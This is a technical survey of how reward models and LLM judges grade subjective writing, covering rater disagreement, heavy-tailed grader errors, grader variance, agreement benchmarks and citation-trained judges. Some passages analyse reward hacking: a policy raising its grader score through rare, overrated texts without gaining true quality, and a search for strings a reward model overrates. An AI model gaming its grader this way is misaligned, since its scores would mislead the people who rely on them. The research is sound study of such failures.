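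The labels may not cover the kinds of text a policy produces during training. If every labelled story has a coherent plot, the labels can't show how much readers mind incoherence, and the policy may start writing incoherent stories. The correlation ρ would then fall as training went on. So the logarithmic ceiling is probably too pessimistic for texts like the labelled ones, and the toy model is probably too optimistic for texts very different from them.

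### Raters who disagree

More labels don't help with every problem. Readers have different tastes, and a reward model is usually trained on their choices without any record of who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what Bradley-Terry fitting learns from these mixed choices. They assume that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair of texts is equally likely to be compared, and that the model can assign any score to each text.

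Fitting then ranks texts by their average win rate against the others. This is the Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. The loss is lowest when each text's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. A text with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the texts by their actual averages. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong.

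Suppose 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Story A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, so the reward model ranks them B, A, C, an order no reader chose. It also predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although 60% of readers prefer A.

This result isn't obviously bad, since B is everyone's first or second choice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That might suit an editor who wants few readers to dislike a story, but it wouldn't suit one who wants bold fiction.

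Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The few who need the grants care a great deal, but each of their votes counts the same as anyone else's. The researchers prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons. Averaging across readers is harmless if their disagreement behaves like the same random noise on every text, but it can go wrong when some texts divide readers more than others.

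*AnyRank* (2026), a paper on ranking robot policies, gives an example in which pairwise comparisons favor the option with the lower average score. One option scores 1 with a 70% chance and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.7. The other always scores 0.8 or 0.9 and averages 0.85. The first option still wins 70% of their comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model ranks it higher, and more data only increases the statistical certainty of that wrong order.

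Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio, which they call distortion: the best average benefit that any policy could achieve, divided by what the trained policy achieves. They let benefits range from 0 to 1 and use β for how sharply each person's choices respond to differences in benefit. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

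(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This comes to 2.5 when β = 5, the value at which someone picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99% of the time. In the proof, a small group strongly prefers one option and a large group slightly prefers all the others, with the groups sized so that every pair of options splits evenly. The labels then don't show which option has the highest average benefit.

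Standard training on a Bradley-Terry score can do far worse than this minimum when a KL limit applies. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which annotators mostly compare options a and b with a popular third option, c, which the starting policy almost never produces. A tiny minority loves b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does, although a is better on average. The KL limit keeps the policy from reaching c, so training moves it to b instead of a.

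The problem comes partly from which pairs people compared. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that when no set of scores fits all the choices, Bradley-Terry fitting finds the scores that match them most closely, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. It therefore fits rare pairs, such as a against b, less accurately in order to fit common ones better. This is another reason to collect comparisons of the policy's own outputs, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how much that would reduce the worst-case loss.

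They also show that Nash learning achieves the lowest possible worst-case distortion. This alternative looks for a policy that is preferred at least as often as any other permitted policy when the two are compared directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead keep a reward model but have it predict a range of scores for each text. On a dataset that mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the text itself explained 0.53 of the variation, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 on the separate sets. A developer could treat such a drop as a sign that one score is covering two standards.

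### Errors with heavy tails

A grader can also fail because a few of its errors are enormous. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the grader's score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. They assume that X is heavy-tailed and V is not. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. They prove that a policy's average score can then rise without limit while its KL divergence from the starting model goes to zero and its true quality gets no better.

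The proof raises the combined probability of all texts that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for a constant c. Because these texts score more than t, the average score rises by at least about c. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

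Suppose a grader's errors exceed t with probability 1/t³. A policy could write as the starting model does 99% of the time and use the remaining 1% for texts with errors above 1,000, which the starting model would write once in a billion tries. This would raise the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.15. If the policy instead wrote one text in 100,000 with an error above a million, the average score would rise by the same amount with a KL divergence of 0.0003. True quality would hardly change in either case, because nearly all the texts would be as they were. If errors exceeded t with probability e^−t instead, the 1% policy would have a KL divergence of about 10.

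When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality as well as the score. The best policy under a penalty of strength λ multiplies each text's probability by exp(U/λ), where the score U is the sum of true quality V and error X. This factor splits into exp(V/λ) and exp(X/λ), and the second part favours good and bad texts equally because the errors are independent of quality.

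Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. They also searched for strings that Starling overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. A stronger search might find strings that Starling overrates more, but a judge that can only give scores from 0 to 9 would still be safe from this particular failure, because its errors have a maximum size.

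Even with light tails, a grader can be unsafe because its errors may depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution. The grader is exactly right about texts more than one standard deviation from average. On the middling texts within that range, its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. A text that scores above 4 is several hundred times more likely to be middling than excellent. The average quality of the selected texts never exceeds one standard deviation above the mean, however high the developer sets the cutoff. I find this more worrying for soft domains than the heavy-tailed case because the overall distribution of scores wouldn't look unusual.

 

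The optimisation method also matters. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that picking the highest-scoring of n responses avoids the severe form of the failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. This selection can make any text at most n times more likely, so a one-in-a-billion string stays rare.

### Accurate graders that teach slowly

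Accuracy measures only whether a grader ranks texts correctly, but training also depends on how far apart its scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study policies that learn by small steps towards higher average reward. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as v^(−1/3) as v shrinks, where v is the variance of the grader's scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt.

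Each step depends on how far the responses' scores are from their average, so the policy barely moves if all the likely responses score nearly the same. Razin and colleagues also ruled out a slow start followed by a sudden acceleration by showing that the higher derivatives shrink along with the first.

Suppose a policy writes two responses equally often. One grader scores the better response 1 and the worse one −1, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both graders are perfectly accurate, but the first training step under the second grader is a hundred times smaller.

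Multiplying the second grader's scores by 100 would fix this example, and Liu and colleagues' training loop does something similar by dividing each group of scores by its spread. But rescaling enlarges noise along with real differences, and it can't help when the scores are identical. It also can't fix a grader that uses most of its range on texts the policy never writes. A reward model trained on amateur stories might separate good amateur stories from bad ones very well but give nearly the same score to everything a strong policy produces. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two graders is better can depend on the starting policy.

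They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a public reward model called ArmoRM as the truth. Some graders learned from comparisons of the policy's own responses, and others from comparisons of other models' responses. One more grader kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed its scores together. All scores were on a common scale:

| Grader | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
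|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with a grader's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with its accuracy on other models' responses. The negative correlations are due in large part to the squeezed grader, which was always right but improved the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

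For the first couple of passes, training on an imperfect grader even beat training on ArmoRM itself. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect graders and sometimes fell. High variance speeds up learning even when the grader is inaccurate. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match.

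Accuracy matters more when a developer uses a grader only to pick the best of several finished responses than when the grader is used for training. A perfectly accurate grader is always the best choice for picking responses, however close together its scores are. Accuracy on standard benchmarks may not predict how well a grader works for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench 2 tended to improve the policy less, and that accuracy on the training prompts predicted improvement much better.

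## How well graders match human choices on fixed texts

Most evidence about graders comes from one kind of experiment that is easy to run. Researchers hold back some pairs of texts that people have already compared, then ask the grader which text in each pair is better. The grader's static agreement is the percentage of pairs in which it picks the text people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. The best possible score is harder to work out, because people disagree and no grader can match them all.

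### The ceiling set by disagreement

Suppose two readers pick the same story 70% of the time. Suppose also that there is a consensus about which story is better, and that each reader matches it with probability q, independently of the other. The readers agree if both match the consensus or both miss it, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.7

Solving gives q ≈ 0.82, so a grader that predicted the consensus perfectly would match any one reader only about 82% of the time. It would match the majority vote of three such readers 91% of the time, so pooling labels raises the maximum possible agreement even if the grader stays the same.

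Even 82% is optimistic, because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If readers were instead unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two readers would still agree 70% of the time, but a grader that didn't know whose choice it was predicting couldn't beat 70% either. So when two readers agree 70% of the time, the grader's ceiling is between 70% and 82%.

Measured agreement on creative work varies a lot. Researchers often report it as kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When people choose both options about equally often, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1, so 70% agreement is a kappa of 0.4. For *CreativeInstruct* (2026), three students compared two language models' answers to 14 shared prompts. Their kappa was 0.72 on which answers were more creative, 0.42 on which were more diverse, and −0.17 on which were better written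 or otherwise of higher quality. Fourteen prompts are too few to take the negative figure literally, but the researchers dropped quality from the human comparison and used automatic metrics for it, so they had no human agreement to check those metrics against.

*CreativityPrism* (2025) likewise dropped story writing from its tests of LLM judges because annotators found the stories too subjective to judge. This is sensible for one study, but if many researchers do the same, published agreement rates will come mostly from questions people easily agree on. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) warns that when agreement is near chance, a majority vote depends on which annotators happened to take part.

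LLM judges often match experts about three-quarters of the time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts judge each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the expert majority on 75.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%, but their kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, differed more, at 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini. If experts usually prefer one system's work, a judge can score well above 50% by usually preferring it too.

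In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), the judge SciJudge-30B agreed with expert annotators 77% of the time when comparing the likely impact of research proposals. GPT-5.1 agreed with them about 72% of the time when comparing originality. Each figure rests on around 60 comparisons, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points. A score in the mid-70s could be close to perfect or fairly poor, depending on how often the experts agree with each other.

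### Two tests of creative writing

In LitBench, trained graders matched readers' votes 78% of the time, and the best prompted judge 73%. To use more reliable votes, Fein and colleagues dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. They also required the more popular story in each pair to be the newer one, since older stories have had longer to collect votes.

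This filtering helped more than extra data. Small reward models levelled off at 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to posting time, and the one that favoured long stories levelled off at 70% despite training on 1.03 million pairs. Both did worse than models trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs. Judges trained to name the winner directly reached about 78%, while those also trained to write out their reasoning first, by imitating GPT-4.1's explanations, reached 72%.

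The study with new stories was less encouraging. For each prompt, crowd workers compared the stories that the reward model had scored highest and lowest out of 64. Fein and colleagues report that the workers chose the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, those two would be nearly five standard deviations apart, so a grader that had learned these readers' taste should have matched their choices more often.

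*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test called WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models wrote answers to prompts in 51 categories, from poems to apology letters. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of answers entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't very different. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

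Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% on these pairs, and 14 prompted judges averaged about 54%. Ying and colleagues conclude that standard reward models mostly learn to detect errors and are poor at judging style or originality. That may be right, but the four models differed considerably. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English, far too high to be chance on 1,200 pairs. Another, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, so its failure on poetry isn't very informative. Its English scores also match those of a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model to the decimal in seven of eight genres, so one of the two rows is probably a copying mistake.

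Ying and colleagues also tested three reasoning judges trained on preferences. The 81.8% they report for this kind of grader is the best judge's score in English. Across two languages, the three judges' six scores range from 50.3% to 81.8% and average 64.6%. Another judge of the same family and size, built on a different base model, scored only 56.8% in English, so reasoning alone can't explain the best result. Among the prompted judges, those that reason did no better than the others. Still, one judge reaching 81.8% suggests that the labels are fairly predictable and that the low scores elsewhere aren't just due to disagreement among annotators.

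The large differences in scores between genres are also weaker evidence than they look. For example, AceMath-7B got 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the scores in that category are multiples of one-eleventh, so the category probably contained 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right. With 21 models, eight genres and two languages, some scores that extreme will turn up by chance.

Graders do much better on LitBench than on WritingPreferenceBench, partly because of their training data. The graders that scored 78% on LitBench had learned from the same forum that supplied the test, while none of the graders tested on WritingPreferenceBench had trained on its annotators' choices. But two prompted judges that had trained on neither benchmark also did worse on WritingPreferenceBench. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70.0% on LitBench and 56.6% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, while DeepSeek-R1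 scored 71.0% and 49.3%. Something about the pairs or the labels must have caused those drops.

Several differences between the benchmarks could explain their different results. LitBench uses amateurs' stories from Reddit, judged by users' pooled votes, while WritingPreferenceBench uses language models' writing, scored by a few annotators trained on a common standard. The losing stories in LitBench may also have flaws that WritingPreferenceBench filtered out. Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on five other sets of writing comparisons, largely of text by language models, and it scored 67% on one but between 47% and 54% on the other four. This suggests that the texts are a cause, although the labels also changed.

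### Stories by people and stories by models

The source of the writing also matters in *StoryAlign*. In its benchmark, a grader picks the best of four stories, so guessing gets 25%. GPT-4o got 66.3%, the highest score of any existing grader, while several scalar reward models did worse than guessing. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 53.5% to 75.0% after training on about 100,000 story pairs.

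These scores look low beside LitBench's only because each choice is among four stories instead of two. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the three losing stories are equally attractive, a score of 66.3% on four stories corresponds to about 86% on pairs, and 75.0% corresponds to 90%.

The labels are also easier to predict than readers' own choices would be. When all four stories came from language models, four other language models scored them and people checked the result. Annotators ranked the stories themselves only when the models strongly disagreed. When a person wrote one of the stories, that story was always the right answer. In much of the training data, too, the winner is either the human text or a version that a model wrote with the human text as a guide, so the trained grader may have learned partly to recognise human writing.

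A better test used human rankings of stories all from one Llama model, so graders couldn't succeed by spotting human writing. Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and each grader chose a favourite from each set. In comparisons with other reward models, the trained graders picked the worse story less than 30% of the time.

Prompted judges may overrate language models' stories so much that their scores can't be used to compare the stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), an LLM judge's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity. The judge gave every story by a language model full marks for originality, value and several other qualities, so a policy would have nothing to learn from those scores.

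### More votes, flat results

More data might help graders that do poorly on subjective questions. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldPM* by training Qwen models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers. They tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on several kinds of test.

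The loss fell steadily as the number of pairs grew on tests with planted errors or irrelevant answers. On questions with a right answer, such as mathematics and coding, the largest model improved on every test, while the smallest didn't improve on any. More data didn't improve results on subjective tests for any model size, and the loss sometimes rose. The subjective tests used votes from Chatbot Arena (a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers), expert annotators' preferences, and preferences labelled by GPT-4.

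Wang and colleagues think the main reason is a conflict over style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length, judging correctly 82% of pairs in which people preferred the longer answer but only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. Further training raised the second figure without lowering the first, so the models relied less on length. If the voters in a subjective test like long, heavily formatted answers, a grader that has stopped favouring them will do worse on that test while improving in other ways.

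To check, the researchers adjusted the results for length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter model then beat the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, so length and formatting had hidden some of the benefit of size. But more training data still didn't help, and the researchers leave the reason as an open question. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the results on the expert annotators' preferences were also flat, and the adjustment hardly changed them.

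A low human ceiling can't fully explain the flat results either. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs predicted 62.8% of the Arena votes. The 72-billion-parameter model reached 68.9% after further training on a different set of 800,000 comparisons, so there was room to improve. A model trained only on votes from the mathematics site did as well as one trained on the whole network, at 62.9%. Perhaps a model trained on forum votes learns some general signs of a good answer fairly quickly, and then mostly learns about correctness.

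The extra votes helped a little when human labels were scarce. With about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted 64.8% of Arena votes when it started from an ordinary language model and 66.7% when it started from the one trained on Stack Exchange. On a test of choosing correct code, starting from the Stack Exchange model raised accuracy from 70.5% to 78.8%. However, the subjective tests consist mainly of chatbot answers, and training on votes from a forum of fiction readers might have improved the grader's judgment of stories more.

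### What programs and written criteria leave out

Besides having enough labels, a grader must be able to represent whatever made people choose. Spangher and colleagues measured how well a grader can predict people's preferences when it sees only the results of programs, when it also sees scores on written criteria, and when it can read the text itself.

Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. It records choices people were already making, such as voting for a joke, accepting a paper or putting an article on a homepage. The researchers count 317 million judgments, but most of these are totals of votes and engagement, and only 16 million are individually recorded decisions. The main comparisons use 28 of the 42 prediction tasks.

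For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three graders:

1. The program grader uses measurements that code can make, such as whether a software change passes its tests or how a story divides into paragraphs.
2. The criteria grader adds written criteria that an LLM judge scores, such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages. Language models proposed these criteria from labelled examples or drew them from a large collection of existing rubrics.
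3. The full grader is an 8-billion-parameter Llama that trains on the text and the labels. It can also see the criteria scores.

They compared the graders by AUC, the chance that a grader scores a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of recoverable preference that criteria capture is

(criteria AUC − 0.5) / (full AUC − 0.5)

For votes on Reddit stories, that is (0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5), or 57%. The other 43% is what the full grader could learn from the text that the criteria missed. The best AUCs on some of the tasks were:

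| What the grader predicts | Programs | Criteria | Full grader | Share captured by criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| A paper's citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of a conference paper | not given | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
| Votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| An agency's response to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
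| Accepted answers about coding | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| News coverage of a press release | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.774 | 91% |
| Accepted answers about mathematics | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |

On average, criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the full grader could recover in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 66% in academia and fiction. The full grader was a fairly small model, and a better one might recover more that the criteria miss. For conference papers, the scores of half the reviewers predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full grader, but those reviewers had helped to make the decision.

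In the introduction, Spangher and colleagues group humour with fiction and peer review as a field where criteria capture only 61% to 85% of preference, but they then call humour highly articulable and add in a footnote that jokes apparently can be explained in words. The scores mostly support the footnote. Criteria captured 85% for votes on jokes, 88% for a television show's picks from its joke contests, 81% for a newspaper's humour contest, and 96% for moderators' decisions about which jokes to remove from a Reddit forum. The exception was 68% for removals across five forums with different rules. The average is about 83%, near the top of the range in the introduction and far above fiction. Programs captured only about half of the recoverable preference in joke votes.

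An obvious objection is that the researchers may simply have missed some criteria. They estimated how much these could add with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. Suppose the latest round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a share μ of the criteria it proposed were new. The estimated limit on the value of all the criteria still to be found is then

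G · μ / (1 − μ)

For instance, if a round adds 0.01 and half its proposals are new, further searching should add at most another 0.01. This assumes that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested the limit by stopping earlier searches partway and seeing how much the rest of each search added, and the limit held all 30 times.

More criteria seem unlikely to close the gap for story votes. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. But undiscovered criteria could add as much as 0.130 to the AUC for press releases, where the gap is only 0.025. More searching could also close the small gaps for conference papers chosen for special presentation and for the television joke contests. No experts in these fields wrote criteria for the study. An experienced fiction editor might suggest a criterion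 that a language model wouldn't, although the LLM judge would still need to be able to recognise it.

Another objection is that votes and citations reflect exposure as well as quality, since a story gets more votes if more people see it. Exposure that can't be predicted from the text makes all three graders less accurate, so it can't create a gap between them. But exposure can create a gap if the text helps predict it. If fans of one genre vote more, for example, the full grader can learn to favour that genre even if its stories are no better.

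Spangher and colleagues listed up to 70 such variables for each of 13 tasks and removed the part of the full grader's score that the variables could predict. The full grader's AUC then fell from 0.792 to 0.737 for story votes, still well above the criteria grader's, and from 0.884 to 0.773 for citations, also above the criteria grader's. The two graders nearly tied on one of the tasks about public comments, and in the other ten tasks the full grader fell to the criteria grader's level or below it.

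The researchers point out that this correction is harsh because it also removes real quality. A story may be better partly because it is longer. So the gap on the ten tasks may be real, but those tasks aren't good evidence for it. For conference paper acceptance, the unwanted variables alone predicted decisions better than the criteria did, with an AUC of 0.690, and the researchers treat that gap as unresolved. The strongest evidence that written criteria miss something important therefore comes from two tasks, story votes and citations, both of which pool the choices of many people.

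That fits a broader pattern. Criteria captured the largest share of the recoverable preference when editors or juries picked a few winners, and the smallest when crowds voted. Spangher and colleagues suggest that large groups develop shared tastes that nobody has put into words. They found no gap for a guest editor's favourite flash fiction, but the full grader's AUC there was only 0.593, so hardly any of the preference was predictable and the lack of a gap may mean little.

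The gap affects which texts a grader picks. The researchers had the graders choose among real competing texts, such as stories for the same prompt. The full grader matched people's choices more often than the other grader in 13 of 16 tasks. For stories, the advantage was about 6 percentage points, and when the two graders chose different stories, the full grader matched people's choice 1.5 times as often as the other. For citations, it did so 4.4 times as often.

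For a developer with few labels, the criteria grader's results may be a more realistic guide than the full grader's. *Auto-Rubric* showed that written criteria can come from a few dozen comparisons, while the full grader learned from thousands of labelled texts on most tasks. With a criteria grader, the developer could expect to lose little when judging answers about code, but perhaps two-fifths of the predictable preference when judging stories for a crowd.

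### The limits of a fixed set of texts

Benchmarks tend to leave out the hardest comparisons. Fein and colleagues required a clear difference in votes, and Ying and colleagues required a difference of a full point on a four-level scale. During training, a grader has to rank several answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and these may be almost equally good. If a grader's errors are normally distributed and it is right 78% of the time on pairs with a certain gap in quality, it will be right 65% of the time when the gap is half as large and 58% when it is a quarter as large.

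A fixed test also doesn't show whether a grader's errors consistently favour one kind of text, such as long stories, and it includes no texts chosen because the grader scored them highly.

Spangher and colleagues did look at top-scoring texts in the experiment that produced the necromancer stories. Three language models wrote 18 new answers to each prompt, following instructions that ranged from writing in a polished literary style to writing like someone replying on a phone. On average, the full grader's top-scoring answer ranked at about the 70th percentile by the criteria grader's scores, while the criteria grader's top-scoring answer ranked at only about the 60th by the full grader's. This makes sense, because the full grader uses the criteria scores along with other things it has learned that are unavailable to the criteria grader. A policy trained only on the criteria might therefore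 lose some qualities that readers like but the criteria don't mention. But no people judged these texts, and the researchers left training against the graders to later work.

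## Tests on new fields, later years, other readers and altered texts

A grader can match people's choices on one collection of texts for reasons that hold only in that collection. If a forum's voters like long stories, a grader that has learned mainly to favour length will do well on other stories from that forum but badly with readers who prefer short ones. To check for this, researchers change something between training and testing. Some use texts that differ naturally, such as papers from a later year. Others alter a text in a way that shouldn't affect its merit and see whether the grader's verdict changes.

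### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with natural differences in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained a reasoning judge, Scientific Judge, to predict which of two scientific papers had more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million preprints posted through 2024. Both papers in a pair came from the same narrow field and about the same time, and the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total.

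The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and picks a winner. It was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization, which was also used to train C2's judges. The judge made eight attempts at each pair and received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

In testing, the judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was right both times. These are the scores of the largest Qwen3 model, which has 30 billion parameters:

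| What the pairs test | Number of pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same fields and years as in training | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

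OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, with only a prompt, scored 81.6% on the first test. It got 11 fewer pairs right out of 1,000 than the trained judge, a difference too small to show which is better. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science, and the trained judge did better on mathematics and physics.

The strict scoring makes some of the gains look larger than they are. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first paper would score zero. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, started at 5.3%, so it must have been choosing mostly by position. Its rise to 61.9% comes partly from learning to ignore the order. The larger models started much higher, but some of their gains may also come from learning to ignore the order.

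The 2025 result is good evidence that the judge didn't just memorise which papers did well. Qwen3's pretraining could have included some 2025 papers and signs of how people received them, so Tong and colleagues also looked at 194 pairs from after the model's release. The judge still scored 81.4% on those pairs.

Judges built on older models lost more accuracy on later papers. Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.5% on the main test but only 73.9% on papers from 2025. The older and newer judges were trained on the same pairs, so the difference probably comes from pretraining. A model pretrained on more recent work can better predict what researchers in the field now value.

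To test new fields, the researchers trained separate judges on computer science alone, about a tenth of the pairs. The Qwen3 judge then scored 82.7% on computer science, almost as much as with all the data, but 70.9% on physics, compared with 81.2% when its training included physics. The smaller number of pairs can't be the main reason for the drop, since the computer science score barely changed. Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, scored 79.1% on physics after training on computer science alone, almost the same as the 79.4% it scored when its training also included nearly 600,000 physics pairs. Tong and colleagues don't explain the difference between the models. Some of what makes a paper widely cited is evidently common to many fields, but how much of it a judge learns from one field seems to depend on the starting model.

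### Popularity and merit

One objection is that citations measure popularity. Scientists may cite a paper because its author is famous, its topic is fashionable, or it released a dataset they need. The judge is explicitly prompted to identify which paper has more citations, and in a published example its reasoning includes topic relevance and "citation momentum" as factors.

Pairing papers by field and date removes the crudest of these effects. For a stricter test, Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs of papers from the same quarter and subfield, with the same computer-science professor linked to both. They also collected 245 pairs with very similar topics, as measured by their embeddings. Training improved both Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets.

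The judge may have trained on some of the papers in the same-professor set. The researchers removed papers that were in their main test pool, but they don't mention removing papers that were in the training pairs. The similar-topic set doesn't have this problem because it comes from held-out papers. It rules out a judge that relies only on which topics are fashionable, but not one that has learned what a crowd-pleasing abstract sounds like.

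Review scores seem to answer the objection better, because reviewers are supposed to judge a submission's merit, usually before it has collected many citations. But the test was far easier than choosing between two decent ideas, because it used only papers in the top and bottom tenth by average rating, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale.

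The result for online attention, which includes news stories and social media posts, arguably supports the objection. A judge that learned only from citations predicted attention 86.3% of the time, so some of what it learned is probably what attracts attention. Spangher and colleagues' correction for exposure suggests a similar mixture. Scientific Judge does seem to have learned what makes other researchers take up a paper. Whether that counts as taste depends on how much one trusts researchers to take up the right papers.

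### Research ideas that no person judged

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter judge to train a policy called Scientific Thinker. The policy reads the title and abstract of a highly cited 2025 paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It writes eight of these ideas for each paper. The judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins.

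After training on 4,000 papers, the 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas won 81.5% of comparisons with the untrained policy's ideas, and 83.0% on papers published after those it trained on. Against ideas from three leading models, its win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% afterwards.

However, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the winning ideas by majority vote, with no human judges. They had to pick which "paper" would have more citations. The same three models also wrote the competing ideas in the last comparison. Tong and colleagues point out that this panel was right about 84.4% of pairs of published papers. But a published abstract usually reports work that somebody did, whereas in the paper's own example, both the trained and the untrained policy wrote abstracts announcing successful experiments that nobody had run. The policies were prompted to write an abstract like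 that of a typical paper, which more or less invited this. A judge that reads only the abstract cannot discount the invented results.

When the same Qwen model supplied the rewards without having been trained on citations, the policy's ideas still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising for ideas that an ordinary language model already rated as likely to be cited. Training the judge on 720,341 pairs of citation data added 8.5 points.

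### Newer models' answers

A grader for AI-written text has to stay accurate as the models it grades improve. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well judges do this, using mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions because these have answer keys. Each test pair contained a right answer and a wrong one from the same model. The researchers sorted the models into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. They trained three judges in three different ways on each group's answers.

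All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers to the mathematics problems did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Some of that drop may reflect difficulty, because a strong model's mistakes are presumably harder to spot. It is better to compare judges that differ only in their training data on the same test. On the stronger models' answers, judges trained on such answers beat judges trained on weaker ones by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

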